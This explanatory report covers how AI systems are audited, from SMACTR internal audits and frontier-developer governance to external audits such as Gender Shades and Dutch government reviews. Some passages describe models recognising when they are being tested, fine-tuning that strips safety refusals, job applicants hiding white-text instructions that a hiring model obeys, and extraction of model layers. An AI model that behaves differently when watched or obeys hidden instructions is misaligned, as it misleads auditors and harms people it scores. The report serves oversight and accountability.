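The auditors then begin a failure modes and effects analysis, an engineering method of listing and rating possible failures, to decide what to test first. The photo booth may ignore customers who don't smile the way the software expects, including some autistic people, people from cultures with different customs about smiling, and anyone who wants a serious portrait. The screening tool may raise false alarms, which overwhelm the staff and may separate families that could have recovered, or it may miss a case, which may leave a child injured or dead.

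These errors are hard to balance. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the tool screens 10,000 families, and a child is in serious danger in 200 of them. If the tool catches 80% of those cases and wrongly flags 10% of the other families, it raises 160 correct alarms and 980 false ones, so about six in seven alarms are wrong. Company X could require a higher score for an alarm, which would spare some families an investigation, but the tool would miss more children in danger. Raji and colleagues point out that nobody can choose between such errors without saying what the organisation values, so the auditors should get that statement from the people in charge and write it down.

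### Artifact collection

An artifact here is any document that the development process should have produced. The auditors go through a checklist of these documents before they start testing. If one is missing, they can sometimes make the product team write it, or they can write it themselves.

Datasheets and model cards are especially useful documents. A datasheet explains how a dataset was collected and what it contains. A model card describes what a model is meant for, how well it works for different groups of people, and where it may fail.

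The smile detector was trained on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs. According to the datasheet, 58% of the people in it are labelled female, which is fairly balanced, but only 22% are older than 45. That gives the auditors a reason to test older faces separately. The model card also shows a risk that someone might reuse the detector to judge whether people are happy, though a smile in a photograph is poor evidence of happiness.

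Raji and colleagues fill in these documents only for the photo booth. For the screening tool, the most important entry in the datasheet would probably be how the records define abuse. If they count a child as abused whenever officials removed her from her home, the tool will learn to predict removals, including mistaken ones. This is a problem of construct validity, and the auditors can find it without running the tool.

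### Testing

The auditors now try to make the product fail, starting with the failures they ranked highest. They test the smile detector with images designed to confuse it. For example, they might edit a photograph so that a smiling person looks 30 years older, and check whether the camera still takes the picture. For the screening tool, they write profiles of many different families, then change details that tend to go with race or poverty, such as the neighbourhood, and see whether the score changes.

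In the invented case, the booth works less well for groups that are rare in its training data, which puts the fairness principle at risk. Both products also put privacy at risk, because the booth handles biometric data in the form of faces and the screening tool handles data about children.

The auditors enter each risk in a chart and rate it high, mid or low. They estimate its likelihood from the tests and its severity from the social impact assessment and the interviews. They also add the test results to the failure analysis, because testing often reveals failures that nobody had listed.

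### Reflection

In the last stage, the auditors compare the results with the principles and work out a remediation plan with the engineers. For the photo booth, the engineers train a new version on more varied faces, and the company describes a smile as a pose for the camera, making no claim about emotions. The automatic trigger stays off until the customer switches it on. This also helps customers who want a serious portrait, which more training data would not do. The screen explains how the booth stores and protects the pictures. Company X can approve the product after these changes.

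The screening tool is a harder decision. Raji and colleagues think Company X might put the project on hold or cancel it. The company would first have to ask whether such a tool is acceptable at all, and whether the team can build the safeguards it needs. Real companies sometimes cancel products after an internal review, as Amazon did with its hiring algorithm.

The table shows how some of the principles apply through the audit, and adds a few test details that Raji and colleagues don't specify.

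| Product and principle | Failure mode | Test | Remedy or decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo booth: fairness | The camera ignores some customers' smiles | Compare how often it fires for people of different ages, using edited photographs | Train on more varied faces and make the automatic trigger optional |
| Photo booth: privacy | The booth stores faces without consent | Check what it stores, and when it asks | Ask for consent and explain the storage on screen |
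| Screening tool: safety | The tool misses a child in danger, or flags a family wrongly | Run it on profiles of many different families | Pause or cancel unless the team can build adequate safeguards |
| Screening tool: fairness | Poor families get higher scores for the same behaviour | Change only the details linked to poverty and compare the scores | Pause or cancel unless the team can remove the effect |

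The auditors finish by collecting all the documents in a design history file, an idea borrowed from makers of medical devices, so that someone can later reconstruct who decided what and why. They summarise the file in an audit report.

SMACTR doesn't supply the thresholds. Suppose the new version of the booth responds to 95% of younger customers' smiles and 88% of older customers' smiles. The auditors can report the seven-point gap, but someone still has to decide whether it is acceptable. Raji and colleagues recognise this problem and hope the field will develop standards for it, as safety engineering has for physical risks.

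### Where internal audit sits in a company

Under SMACTR, the auditors may write missing documents and help design the remedies. This makes them useful to the product team, but they would be auditing their own work if they examined the same product again a year later. Many large companies try to prevent such conflicts with the three lines model, a way of dividing up responsibility for risk that comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors, a global professional association. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, explains how it works:

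- The first line consists of the people who make and sell the product. They are responsible for managing its risks. At an AI developer, this would include the team that trains a model.
- The second line consists of specialists in risk, who advise the first line, monitor it and challenge its decisions. A team that runs the company's safety framework would belong here.
- The third line is internal audit. It checks the work of everyone else and reports directly to the board of directors, usually through the board's audit committee.

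The model is popular in finance, and most listed companies have adopted it. It has critics, but it addresses a weakness of boards. Most directors work part-time and depend on what executives tell them. A chief risk officer can tell the board how large a risk is, and the head of internal audit can tell it how far to trust that estimate. In the earlier hospital example, the risk officer would have reported that only 5% of the hacking teams got past the safeguards. An internal auditor could have added that the teams had only one day to try.

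Schuett uses "internal audit" only for a permanent function of this kind. SMACTR is a procedure that any in-house team could follow, as long as it did not build the product. If that team reports to the executive in charge of safety, it belongs to the second line. Internal audit could then check whether the team followed the procedure and whether the engineers made the promised changes.

Schuett argues that frontier developers need an internal audit function because their own assessments of risk are unreliable. A developer may never test for some dangerous ability, or its tests may reveal little about how people will use the model. The people who run the tests may also want to release the model. Internal auditors could question how the company picks its tests and sit in on the meetings where staff interpret the results. They could also check whether the company keeps to its safety framework,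 since pausing development would be extremely expensive and staff therefore have a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards are good enough.

The board would benefit too. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and some of them reportedly felt that he had withheld important information. Schuett admits that nobody can tell whether an internal audit function would have changed anything, but the dismissal shows how much can depend on what directors know. Schuett also says internal auditors could be a contact for whistleblowers. An engineer who fears that a model is dangerous could go to someone outside the management chain without making sensitive details public.

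Internal audits may well achieve less than this. They slow down decisions, executives often find informal ways to influence auditors who are independent on paper, and very few people know both auditing and AI. Schuett cites research from other industries that links internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but this correlation may arise because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors. He still considers an internal audit function worthwhile, but would not rely on developers to adopt one voluntarily. He thinks frontier AI will eventually need regulation, which may include a requirement to have one.

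### Which AI developers have one?

Few developers have publicly committed to internal audits of their AI risks. By 2024, Schuett had found no frontier developer that seemed to have an internal audit function, based on public information. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) scored Anthropic 25% and OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI 0% for involving internal audit in AI governance.

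In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined the published frameworks of twelve developers and gave most of them zero for internal audit. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, because its framework is subject to the company's general governance procedures, including "independent internal audit". But Microsoft's auditors might check only whether staff followed the procedures, not whether the safeguards work. Anthropic got 25% because it promised internal compliance reviews and independent validation of its risk assessments but did not name an audit function. The Emirati company G42 also got some credit, for promising internal compliance audits.

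These scores measure written promises about AI, so a company that scores zero may still have internal auditors. Amazon and Meta both scored zero, but internal audit is standard at listed companies, and their auditors may well examine AI systems even if no safety framework mentions it. Outsiders lack evidence, though, that these auditors examine the most serious AI risks.

European rules give developers a reason to change this. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI models that pose systemic risks, signatories must make someone responsible for assuring the board, or a similar independent body, that their risk management is adequate. The code suggests a head of internal audit, supported by an internal audit function "or equivalent", so a company can choose another arrangement.

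A developer that wants to set up such a function has to decide what it should examine. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, compare three levels:

| Level | Example of a question | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Do the tests for dangerous abilities reflect what the model can really do? | Examines the source of the risk | Expensive, and soon out of date |
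| System | Would the company notice if someone copied the model's weights? | Tests safeguards in daily operation | Doesn't show how dangerous the model is |
| Governance | Who can overrule a decision to delay a release? | Cheap, and stays valid for longer | Can miss technical failures |

The credit agency Equifax is an example of the last weakness. It had documented its risks and written policies for handling incidents, but in 2017 attackers got in through a known flaw it had failed to fix. An auditor who read only the policies would have found little to criticise.

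Gomez and colleagues see advantages in an in-house head of audit who can bring in outside specialists for difficult reviews. The specialists add expertise and credibility, and the company can restrict the most sensitive material to its own staff. It needs careful planning, though, because responsibility for a finding can become unclear. The comparison reflects their judgement, since no frontier developer has published results that could test it.

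Timing is also difficult. Companies usually audit high-risk areas once a year, but Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models came out about every 110 days, so three more could appear before the next audit. They suggest annual audits for governance, more frequent audits for the areas that change fastest, and six-to-eight-week reviews after an incident or an unexpected jump in a model's abilities.

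### An audit at AstraZeneca

*Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (Mökander and Floridi, 2022) describes in detail an audit of the drug company AstraZeneca, which employed over 76,000 people at the time. In November 2020 the company's board published principles for the ethical use of data and AI, and a year later the company had itself audited against them. Over 12 months, Mökander and Floridi attended meetings, read working documents and interviewed 18 people, some of them several times.

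AstraZeneca's audit was partly internal and partly external. The company's internal audit department coordinated it, an outside professional services firm carried it out, and the results went to decision-makers inside the company. The auditors examined how AstraZeneca governed AI across the organization, then looked at selected projects in depth.

Staff at AstraZeneca first disagreed about what counted as AI. The internal audit department worried that a narrow definition would let risks go unnoticed. Some managers and statisticians feared that a broad one would add bureaucracy to methods they had used safely for years. One manager insisted that his team was not doing AI projects, only large-scale analytics with standard statistical techniques. The company settled the matter with a list of examples. The rules covered an automated test that helped assign patients to groups in a clinical trial,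 but not an ordinary statistical test during data analysis.

The examples helped staff classify their own projects, but they didn't give the company a complete list of its AI systems. The auditors therefore had to rely on the business to choose which projects to inspect more closely. This is a serious weakness, because a manager who picks the sample can leave out the project that worries her most. A financial auditor normally chooses the sample herself.

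The departments also understood risk differently. Researchers thought of harm to patients, while sales staff thought of money and contracts. Mökander, Sheth and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance*, recommend letting each department explain how it identifies and manages its own risks, since a single detailed standard may not suit all of them. Three of the five authors worked at AstraZeneca and had helped introduce the principles, so they had first-hand knowledge but also a reason to present the work favourably. This approach makes an audit easier to carry out in a large company, but it makes the findings harder to compare.

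AstraZeneca also required its AI systems to be trained on robust and inclusive data, but when it bought a system, neither its staff nor the auditors could fully check the data the supplier had used. When the auditors asked about one such system, an employee said he had tried to get the data and failed. If a company applies its rules only to systems it builds itself, managers can avoid the rules by buying the riskiest systems.

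The auditors ran no technical tests. They worked from interviews and sample documents, and asked open questions, such as what evidence would show that a system was fair, instead of following a checklist. This led to some good discussions, but one participant did not see what the exercise had to do with AI. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* acknowledges that an audit without technical tests can check how a company manages quality, but can't establish how its AI systems affect people over time.

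Even this light audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 hours of work, roughly equivalent to three or four people working full-time. The company had needed six months to agree on the principles and another year to spread them. Some employees still hadn't heard of the detailed rules when the auditors arrived. The prospect of an audit pushed managers to discuss the principles with their teams and set up procedures, but one interviewee felt the need to remind colleagues that the audit was not the reason for this work.

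Mökander and Floridi did not measure whether any AI system improved. AstraZeneca also funded Mökander's doctorate, through a studentship that Oxford University administered, and they name this as a possible source of bias. The study is therefore weak evidence on whether such audits work, though it is good evidence of what makes them difficult.

Some of these gaps seem to be common. *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (2024), based on interviews with 34 people involved in AI ethics audits in seven countries, found that the audits follow the same stages as financial audits but often lack strong involvement of the people affected, ways to measure success, and reports for outsiders. Under SMACTR, auditors should involve members of marginalised groups in the first stage, so practice seems to have fallen well short of the framework.

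### Is an internal audit worth trusting?

The main strength of an internal audit is that it can prevent harm. An outsider who tests the finished photo booth can show that it doesn't work for older customers, but only after some have paid for pictures they didn't get. An insider can find the cause in the training data months earlier, when it is easier to fix. She can talk to the engineer who chose the data and examine versions of the model the company will never release. She can also recommend dropping the product before it has customers and a sales target.

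An internal auditor works for the company she is auditing. She may hope for promotion, own shares or like her colleagues. Raji and colleagues accept that internal auditors share an interest with the people they examine, and warn that audits can become "acts of reputation management". Reporting to the board protects the auditor from the product team, but it doesn't help much if the directors want the launch as much as the executives do.

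SMACTR also leaves the final decision to the company's leaders. If the auditors recommend cancelling the screening tool, an executive can launch it anyway. A board could make the auditors harder to ignore by requiring executives to answer every serious finding in writing and having the auditors check later whether the company made the promised changes. Even then, the company wouldn't have to publish the report, so the families whom the tool will score may never learn that anyone objected.

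For these reasons, an internal audit is more useful to a company looking for its own faults than to an outsider trying to judge whether the company is safe, and an unpublished audit shouldn't reassure the public at all.

### What insiders can give to outsiders

The documents from an internal audit can still help an external auditor, who would otherwise spend much of her time working out how the product was built. Several are especially useful:

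- The datasheets and model cards tell her what the model learned from and where the developers expect it to fail.
- The list of failure modes shows her which threats the company considered.
- With the test cases and the full results, she can repeat some of the tests and see whether the summary was fair.
- The design history file shows who made each decision and whether anyone overruled the auditors.
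- The remediation plan gives her a set of promises to check.

Companies will want to withhold some of this. Anthropic, for instance, redacts parts of its published Risk Reports for reasons such as protecting details of its training methods. An outside reviewer who sees the full text can tell readers whether any of the redacted material would change the conclusion.

Employees may write less frankly if they expect outsiders to read their notes, so the external auditor should treat the documents as a starting point and check the important claims herself. If Company X states in its plan that the new smile detector works for older customers, she can take 100 people over 60 to a photo booth and count the pictures.

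## How do external auditors work, and what access do they need?

An external auditor can count the pictures at a photo booth without the company's permission. To read the code or interview the engineers, she usually needs an invitation, although public bodies can often demand access to government systems. What an external auditor can find depends on how much she can see and who chose her questions.

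### Testing without the company's help

In the early 1980s, travel agents who used SABRE, an airline booking system, noticed that the first flight listed was often an American Airlines flight, even when it was longer and more expensive than the alternatives. American owned SABRE, and its president told Congress that the airline had created the system to favour its own flights. In 1984 the US aviation regulator made booking systems disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked.

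Few websites have to disclose as much. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) describes five ways to examine them. A researcher might use one to test whether a job site shows women fewer well-paid jobs than men.

- In a code audit, she reads the ranking software. She can see which information it uses, but she is unlikely to find a line that openly discriminates. The problem may appear only when the code runs on real data. Reddit published much of its ranking code, and expert programmers still disagreed about what one part of it did.
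- In a noninvasive user audit, she asks men and women which jobs they saw, or collects their results with a browser plug-in. This shows what real people get. But the men and women may also differ in experience or in what they searched for, so she can't tell what caused a gap. If she relies on their memories, some of the answers will be wrong.
- In a scraping audit, a script sends the site many queries and saves the results. A journalist used this method to count 76,897 "micro-genres" of film on Netflix. It covers a lot of public pages quickly, but a script that behaves unlike any user won't show what a particular woman sees when she logs in.
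- In a sock puppet audit, programs impersonate users. The researcher creates accounts that differ only in gender, so a consistent difference in the jobs they see must come from gender. The accounts are fake, however, which most sites forbid.
- In a crowdsourced audit, she recruits people to run the searches and send her the results. Sites have less reason to object to human users, but she has to pay them or find volunteers.

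A 2015 sock puppet experiment, *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* by Datta, Tschantz and Datta, shows that outside testing can detect unequal treatment without revealing who is responsible for it. The researchers ran 1,000 simulated browsers, told Google that half belonged to men and half to women, and had them all visit job sites. Google then showed an advertisement for coaching towards executive jobs paying over $200,000 to the "men" 1,852 times and to the "women" 318 times. Because the researchers had assigned the genders at random, they could conclude that gender caused the difference. They could not tell whether Google's software had learned the pattern, the advertiser had asked for men, or other advertisers had paid more to reach women.

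Sandvig and colleagues preferred crowdsourcing, mainly because they feared that scripts and fake accounts would violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American law against unauthorised access to computers. Sandvig and three other academics later challenged the law in court, and in 2020 a federal judge ruled that breaking a website's terms of service is not in itself a crime under the act. Urman (2024) notes that courts had already found the older kind of audit, which used human testers or fictitious letters, to be legal.

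Companies can still shut researchers out. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose volunteers had installed a plug-in that recorded the political advertisements they saw.

Outside tests also raise an ethical problem, because they rarely work if the people or companies being tested know about them. Researchers accept the deception when the question is important enough, but the people deceived may object. Two dozen New York restaurant owners sued a business professor and his university after he studied customer service by sending restaurants invented complaints of food poisoning.

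### Gender Shades and its follow-up

Gender Shades, a well-known external audit of AI from 2018, tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classifies faces as male or female. Existing test sets contained mostly lighter-skinned faces, so Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru built their own. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, labelled each by gender and skin type, and submitted them to the three companies' products.

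All three had error rates of at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men, but between 20.8% and 34.7% for darker-skinned women. Their overall error rates, between about 6% and 12%, hid most of this gap.

Buolamwini and Gebru told the companies their results before publishing them. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. They reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* in 2019.

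| Company | Error for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error for darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Error for lighter-skinned men, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | 0.0% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | 0.0% |

All three companies named in the first audit released new versions within seven months, and all three did much better. Amazon's product, which that audit had not named, misclassified 85 of the 271 darker-skinned women, about the same error rate as IBM and Face++ had in the first audit.

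This is good evidence that public naming made a difference, but it isn't proof. The first round didn't include Amazon or Kairos, so they may also have improved, from an even worse start. The named companies also knew what the test looked like, so they could have improved on well-lit portraits of politicians without improving as much on ordinary photographs.

The measured error rate depends heavily on which answers are counted. When IBM ran a similar test itself, it reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women, but it counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident, whereas Raji and Buolamwini counted every answer. A customer who uses every answer will see an error rate closer to 17%.

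The auditors had only black-box access, which was enough to show the gap and put pressure on the companies, but didn't let them inspect the training data to find the cause. The test also didn't address whether companies should sell software that assigns people a gender from a photograph, since a product could make no errors on this test and still be objectionable.

### An audit by invitation

The hiring company pymetrics has job applicants play computer games that measure traits such as attention and willingness to take risks. Its software then compares their results with those of the client's successful employees. Outsiders would struggle to test the software with simulated applicants, because the simulated applicants would have to play the games as people do.

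Wilson, Mislove and their colleagues could examine it because pymetrics gave them its source code, documentation and data. They describe the audit in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, published in 2021. They and the company fixed the questions beforehand:

- Does the code correctly check each model against the four-fifths rule before a client uses it?
- Does the model use applicants' race or gender directly?
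- Could someone get a biased model past the check?
- Do the company's procedures protect against mistakes and tampering by employees?
- Are the assumptions behind the check reasonable?

The auditors concluded that pymetrics passed after they tried to defeat the check with biased data. This test provided stronger evidence than a review of documents would have.

Fixing the questions in advance stops a company from narrowing the audit when the results look bad, but it also gives the company a say in what the auditors leave out. In this audit, they did not establish whether good players make good employees, or whether the games put disabled applicants at a disadvantage. The computer scientist Manish Raghavan told *MIT Technology Review* that the audit seemed to examine whether pymetrics did what it claimed, not whether that was the right thing to do.

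The criterion also had a weakness, because the company checked race and gender separately. Suppose a tool assesses equal numbers of white men, white women, Black men and Black women, and passes 50%, 52%, 52% and 38% of them, respectively. It passes 51% of men and 45% of women, a ratio of 0.88. It also passes 51% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants, so it satisfies the four-fifths rule for both gender and race. But Black women pass at only 0.73 times the rate of white women and Black men. An auditor who confirms that the code applies the rule correctly will not discover this unless someone asks her to check combinations of race and gender.

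### Nine Dutch government algorithms

A public auditor can choose which systems to audit and what questions to ask about them. In 2021 the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), which examines how the national government spends money and carries out policy, drew up basic requirements for algorithms because the government had none. It then applied them to nine algorithms in use and published the results in *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022).

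The requirements cover governance, the model and its data, privacy, and IT management, and ethical principles apply to all four. The auditors scored the risk that remained on each important element, such as control over who can change the algorithm. A high remaining risk on any one element was enough to fail the audit.

| Algorithms | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Medical fitness to drive, addresses for traffic fines, checks on welfare payments | Passed | The organisations had safeguards for all the important risks |
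| Housing benefit, state pensions, COVID-19 support for businesses | Failed | Weak IT controls |
| Quality of passport photographs, crime prediction, search for migrants' earlier registrations | Failed | Several weaknesses, including missing checks for bias |

The court deliberately chose systems where it expected problems, so the six failures don't mean that two-thirds of Dutch government algorithms are unsafe. It also left out systems no longer in use. One of these was a model that had used nationality in selecting benefit claims, which the data protection authority had found discriminatory.

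The passport case shows how a supplier can limit even a public auditor. The agency had outsourced the software without clear terms about how it should work, and didn't know which characteristics the software used. The court therefore could not rule out that the software rejected photographs of people of some nationalities more often than others.

The police used past crime records to predict where crime would occur, but had not checked whether closer policing of some neighbourhoods had distorted those records. The audit identified this missing check but did not show that the predictions were biased. Showing bias would have required comparing the predictions with better evidence of where crimes took place.

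The government promised improvements, but it also defended some of the systems. Information and privacy officers in the responsible departments judged that all six could stay in use while the organisations fixed the problems. In the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2022), a record of questions from the lower house of parliament and the government's answers, the justice minister pointed out that the court had judged 23 of the police's safeguards effective. She added that in most other cases the police had taken measures but had not documented them well enough. The migration department questioned why a simple search function counted as high-risk. The government also later argued that the court had applied the GDPR where a separate law on police data was relevant.

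Some of these objections have merit. An auditor should use the law that applies, and a safeguard may work even if it is poorly documented. But if the police can't produce records of a check, an outsider has no good reason to assume it took place.

The police kept the prediction system for another three and a half years. According to the Algorithm Register's *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*, they phased it out from 1 December 2025 after their own evaluation. In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het artikel ‘Politie stapte in stilte af van algoritme’*, a later justice minister, van Weel (2026), told parliament that the system's practical value had been unclear and that fixing its shortcomings would not have been worth the effort. He credited the police's internal quality reviews and did not mention the court's audit. The audit may have contributed, but his explanation does not show that it did.

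The court now examines three algorithms in its yearly audit of the government, according to a letter to parliament, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). DutchNews.nl's *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) reports that the court counted 433 AI systems that the government was using or had tested, and that the government had not properly assessed the risks of about half of them. At three a year, the court would need 40 years to examine the 120 in regular use.

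Other inspectors have found errors in a system's results. In February 2026, DutchNews.nl (2026) reported on an inspection of Oxrec, an algorithm that estimates whether an offender will commit another crime. The inspectors' most serious finding was that Oxrec had underestimated the risk of reoffending. In 2020, researchers had warned the justice ministry that Oxrec's use of postcodes could indirectly lead to ethnic profiling. An auditor who investigated only that warning could have missed the underestimated risk.

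### British recruitment tools

Between August 2023 and May 2024, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, audited companies that make AI recruitment tools and had agreed to take part. The ICO assessed the companies against data protection law and excluded generative AI and tools that process biometric data, according to Inside Privacy's *ICO Audit on AI Recruitment Tools*.

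Some tools guessed applicants' gender and ethnicity from their names, and some let recruiters filter out people with legally protected characteristics, according to *AI tools in recruitment* (2024), a summary by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner. The guesses matter to auditors because a company that uses guessed ethnicities to check its tool for bias will put some people in the wrong group and may miss a real difference between groups.

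Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Report on Audit of AI Recruitment Tools* counts 296 recommendations and 42 advisory notes, and lists a lack of accuracy testing and unnecessary collection of personal data among the weaknesses. The ICO (2024) announced that the companies had accepted or partially accepted every recommendation. Some of the organisations audited by the Dutch court responded less favourably, but the companies that accepted the ICO's recommendations had only promised to act on them. "Partially accepted" could mean anything from asking for a small change of wording to refusing the most expensive part.

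The 296 recommendations can't be used as a failure rate for the industry either. They may differ in seriousness and be unevenly spread across companies, and companies that expected to do badly had a reason not to volunteer.

### What deeper access makes possible

Casper and colleagues argue against relying on black-box tests, partly because a system can pass simple statistical checks while reasoning in a biased way. An auditor who can only send inputs also can't study the parts of a system separately or find out why a failure happened, so she can offer little help in fixing it. Nor can she try every input. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 strings of ten tokens, and a dangerous string may look like nonsense that no tester would think to type.

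Each kind of access adds different checks, which the hiring tool can illustrate.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What she might find |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's gender | Women get lower scores |
| Gray-box | Read the probabilities behind each score | Two CVs both score 7, but the man's was much closer to an 8 |
| White-box | Trace, search and alter the model's internal workings | The model infers gender from hobbies and uses it |
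| Outside-the-box | Read the training data, code and earlier test results | The model learned from biased decisions, and the company already knew |

White-box access makes the search for failures much more efficient. The auditor can calculate gradients, which show how slightly changing each part of the input would affect the output. A program then uses the gradients to choose changes that are likely to cause failures, instead of trying strings at random.

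She can also look for information that the model should not use. Suppose the company removes names and gender from every CV. The auditor trains a simple program, called a probe, to predict an applicant's gender from the model's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, that activity contains information about gender drawn from other details in the CV. This doesn't show that gender affects the score, so the auditor then suppresses that information inside the model and checks whether the scores change.

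Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that a model normally refuses to use. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo further on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20. The model then followed almost any harmful instruction. An auditor who tested only the original version would have seen many refusals and might have concluded that the model was safe.

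Deeper access is even more useful now that models often recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic could link Mythos 5.2's awareness of a test to its choices because its researchers could read the model's internal activity. An outside auditor who sees only the model's answers cannot do this.

White-box results need careful interpretation because methods for reading a model's internal activity are still imperfect, and an auditor who alters a model may cause a failure that no user could. Such a failure matters mainly if the company lets customers fine-tune the model or publishes the weights, or if someone could steal them. The auditor should therefore say who could exploit each failure, and how. She also needs black-box tests, because the score that affects applicants comes from the finished product.

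### Secrecy and security

Companies object that deeper access could expose their most valuable secrets. A thief who copied a model's weights could run it without its safeguards. Even gray-box access can reveal more than a company expects. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues used information about output probabilities from the ordinary customer interface to recover an entire layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20.

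An auditor doesn't need her own copy of the model. Casper and colleagues suggest three ways to protect against leaks. The company can give her an interface for running white-box tests on its computers without downloading the weights. For the most sensitive work, she can go to a secure room at the company. Contracts can also make her liable for leaks. These measures lower the risk but don't remove it, since a careless or dishonest auditor can still reveal what she remembers.

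Brundage and colleagues add that some material could go to only a few members of the audit team, working on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also summarise documents that the company will not show to outsiders. They point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and the security testers they hire to break into their systems. AI summaries are the least convincing of these suggestions, because a company that runs the summarising system could influence what the summaries leave out. The auditor would need to check a random sample of summaries against the original documents.

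Keeping code secret can protect the public. Reddit, for example, keeps part of its ranking code private because spammers could use it to manipulate votes. Sandvig and colleagues discuss a proposal by the legal scholar Frank Pasquale to let trusted experts examine such code without publishing it. They like the idea but doubt that reading the code would be enough, so the experts should also be able to run it on realistic data.

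An auditor who works through a company's interface also has to trust that the model behind it is the one customers use. She can test this by opening an ordinary customer account, sending the same questions through both, and comparing the answers. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so she would have to repeat each question many times.

Confidentiality can also hide bad results. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually grant deeper access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. Auditors should settle their right to publish before they start. The contract can protect the model's weights and the details of a security flaw without letting the company suppress a finding that the safeguards failed. Boards, and in some cases regulators, can receive the full text,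 while the public gets a version without the sensitive details.

Even full access is of little use if the company never kept records. Verma and colleagues distinguish transparency, which makes information available, from auditability, which also requires that someone can trace data and decisions and access the logs. They report that AI developers often treat documentation as slow and optional, especially when working on several projects at once. An auditor can interview the engineers about missing records, but they may have left the company or forgotten why they chose a dataset.

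### Three layers for language models

A language model may be part of thousands of products. Someone who audits the model before release can't foresee them all, and someone who audits one product usually can't see how the developer trained the model. In *Auditing large language models*, published in 2023, Mökander, Schuett and colleagues propose dividing the work into three kinds of audit:

- A governance audit examines the company that develops the model, including how it manages risks, assigns responsibility and documents its training data.
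- A model audit tests the model after its initial training but before release. It covers performance, robustness, information security and truthfulness.
- An application audit examines a product built on the model. It checks whether the product's purpose is legal and fits the model's intended uses, and it follows the effects on users over time.

The proposal depends on auditors passing their results to one another. For example, some applicants hide instructions to the hiring tool in white text. A model auditor finds that the language model often obeys instructions hidden in documents, and records this as a limitation. A governance auditor checks whether the developer warns its customers about it. The application auditor reads the warning, submits CVs with hidden text, and discovers that the hiring company's filter misses hidden text in Word documents. She reports this to the hiring company,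 which tells the developer. At the next audits, the governance auditor checks what the developer did with the report, and the model auditor includes Word documents in the tests.

Without these exchanges, each company could assume the other had solved the problem. The developer might expect its customers to filter their documents, while the hiring company expects the model to ignore hidden instructions. Applicants could then still cheat even if both companies passed audits of their own work.

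Mökander, Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the approach needs institutions that can carry out and coordinate the audits, and better methods for measuring a model's properties. It also needs companies to share unflattering results with their customers and suppliers, which many will resist unless a contract or law requires it.

Kim and colleagues tested a smaller combination of process and technical checks on two real systems, a tool that labels business documents and one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They interviewed people involved with each one, compared the work with a list of good practices, and examined the data, models and test results. They found problems specific to each system, and six outside experts gave their views on the method. But the team was testing its own method, and it did not try to show that a better development process leads to better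 outcomes.

Results also go out of date, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding and withdraw it automatically when an assumption no longer holds. Under that rule, the finding that the hiring tool resists hidden text would lapse as soon as the developer replaced the underlying model, even if the hiring company had changed nothing.

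## How are the developers of the most capable models audited?

The company that develops a language model is harder to audit than the hiring company that uses it, because the developer runs many versions at once, including some it never sells, and changes them often. Outsiders have tested language models for years, but published reviews of a developer's own argument that its models are safe seem to have begun only in 2025. Most of those reviews concern Anthropic and come from the non-profit METR.

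### The company as the unit of audit

Brundage and colleagues want auditors of frontier developers to cover four kinds of risk:

- Intentional misuse, such as cyberattacks, fraud or the development of biological weapons with a model's help.
- Unintended behaviour, where a system does harm that neither its developer nor its user wanted. It may permanently delete important files, for example, or pursue goals of its own.
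- Failures of information security, such as the theft of a model's weights or of users' data.
- Emergent social phenomena, which arise from the way people and AI interact. Emotional dependence on a chatbot is one example.

The auditor would check the company's claims about each kind of risk and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and the best practice in the industry. Brundage and colleagues judge that the policies of leading developers fully cover only information security, so an audit against company policy alone would leave gaps in the other three kinds of risk.

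They compared their list with the 300 latest entries in the AI Incident Database. The list covered every incident that involved frontier AI and did very significant harm. This is limited support, because a database of known incidents can't include a theft nobody noticed or a harm that hasn't happened yet. The list also deliberately omits gradual social changes, such as people losing analytical skills because they rely on AI.

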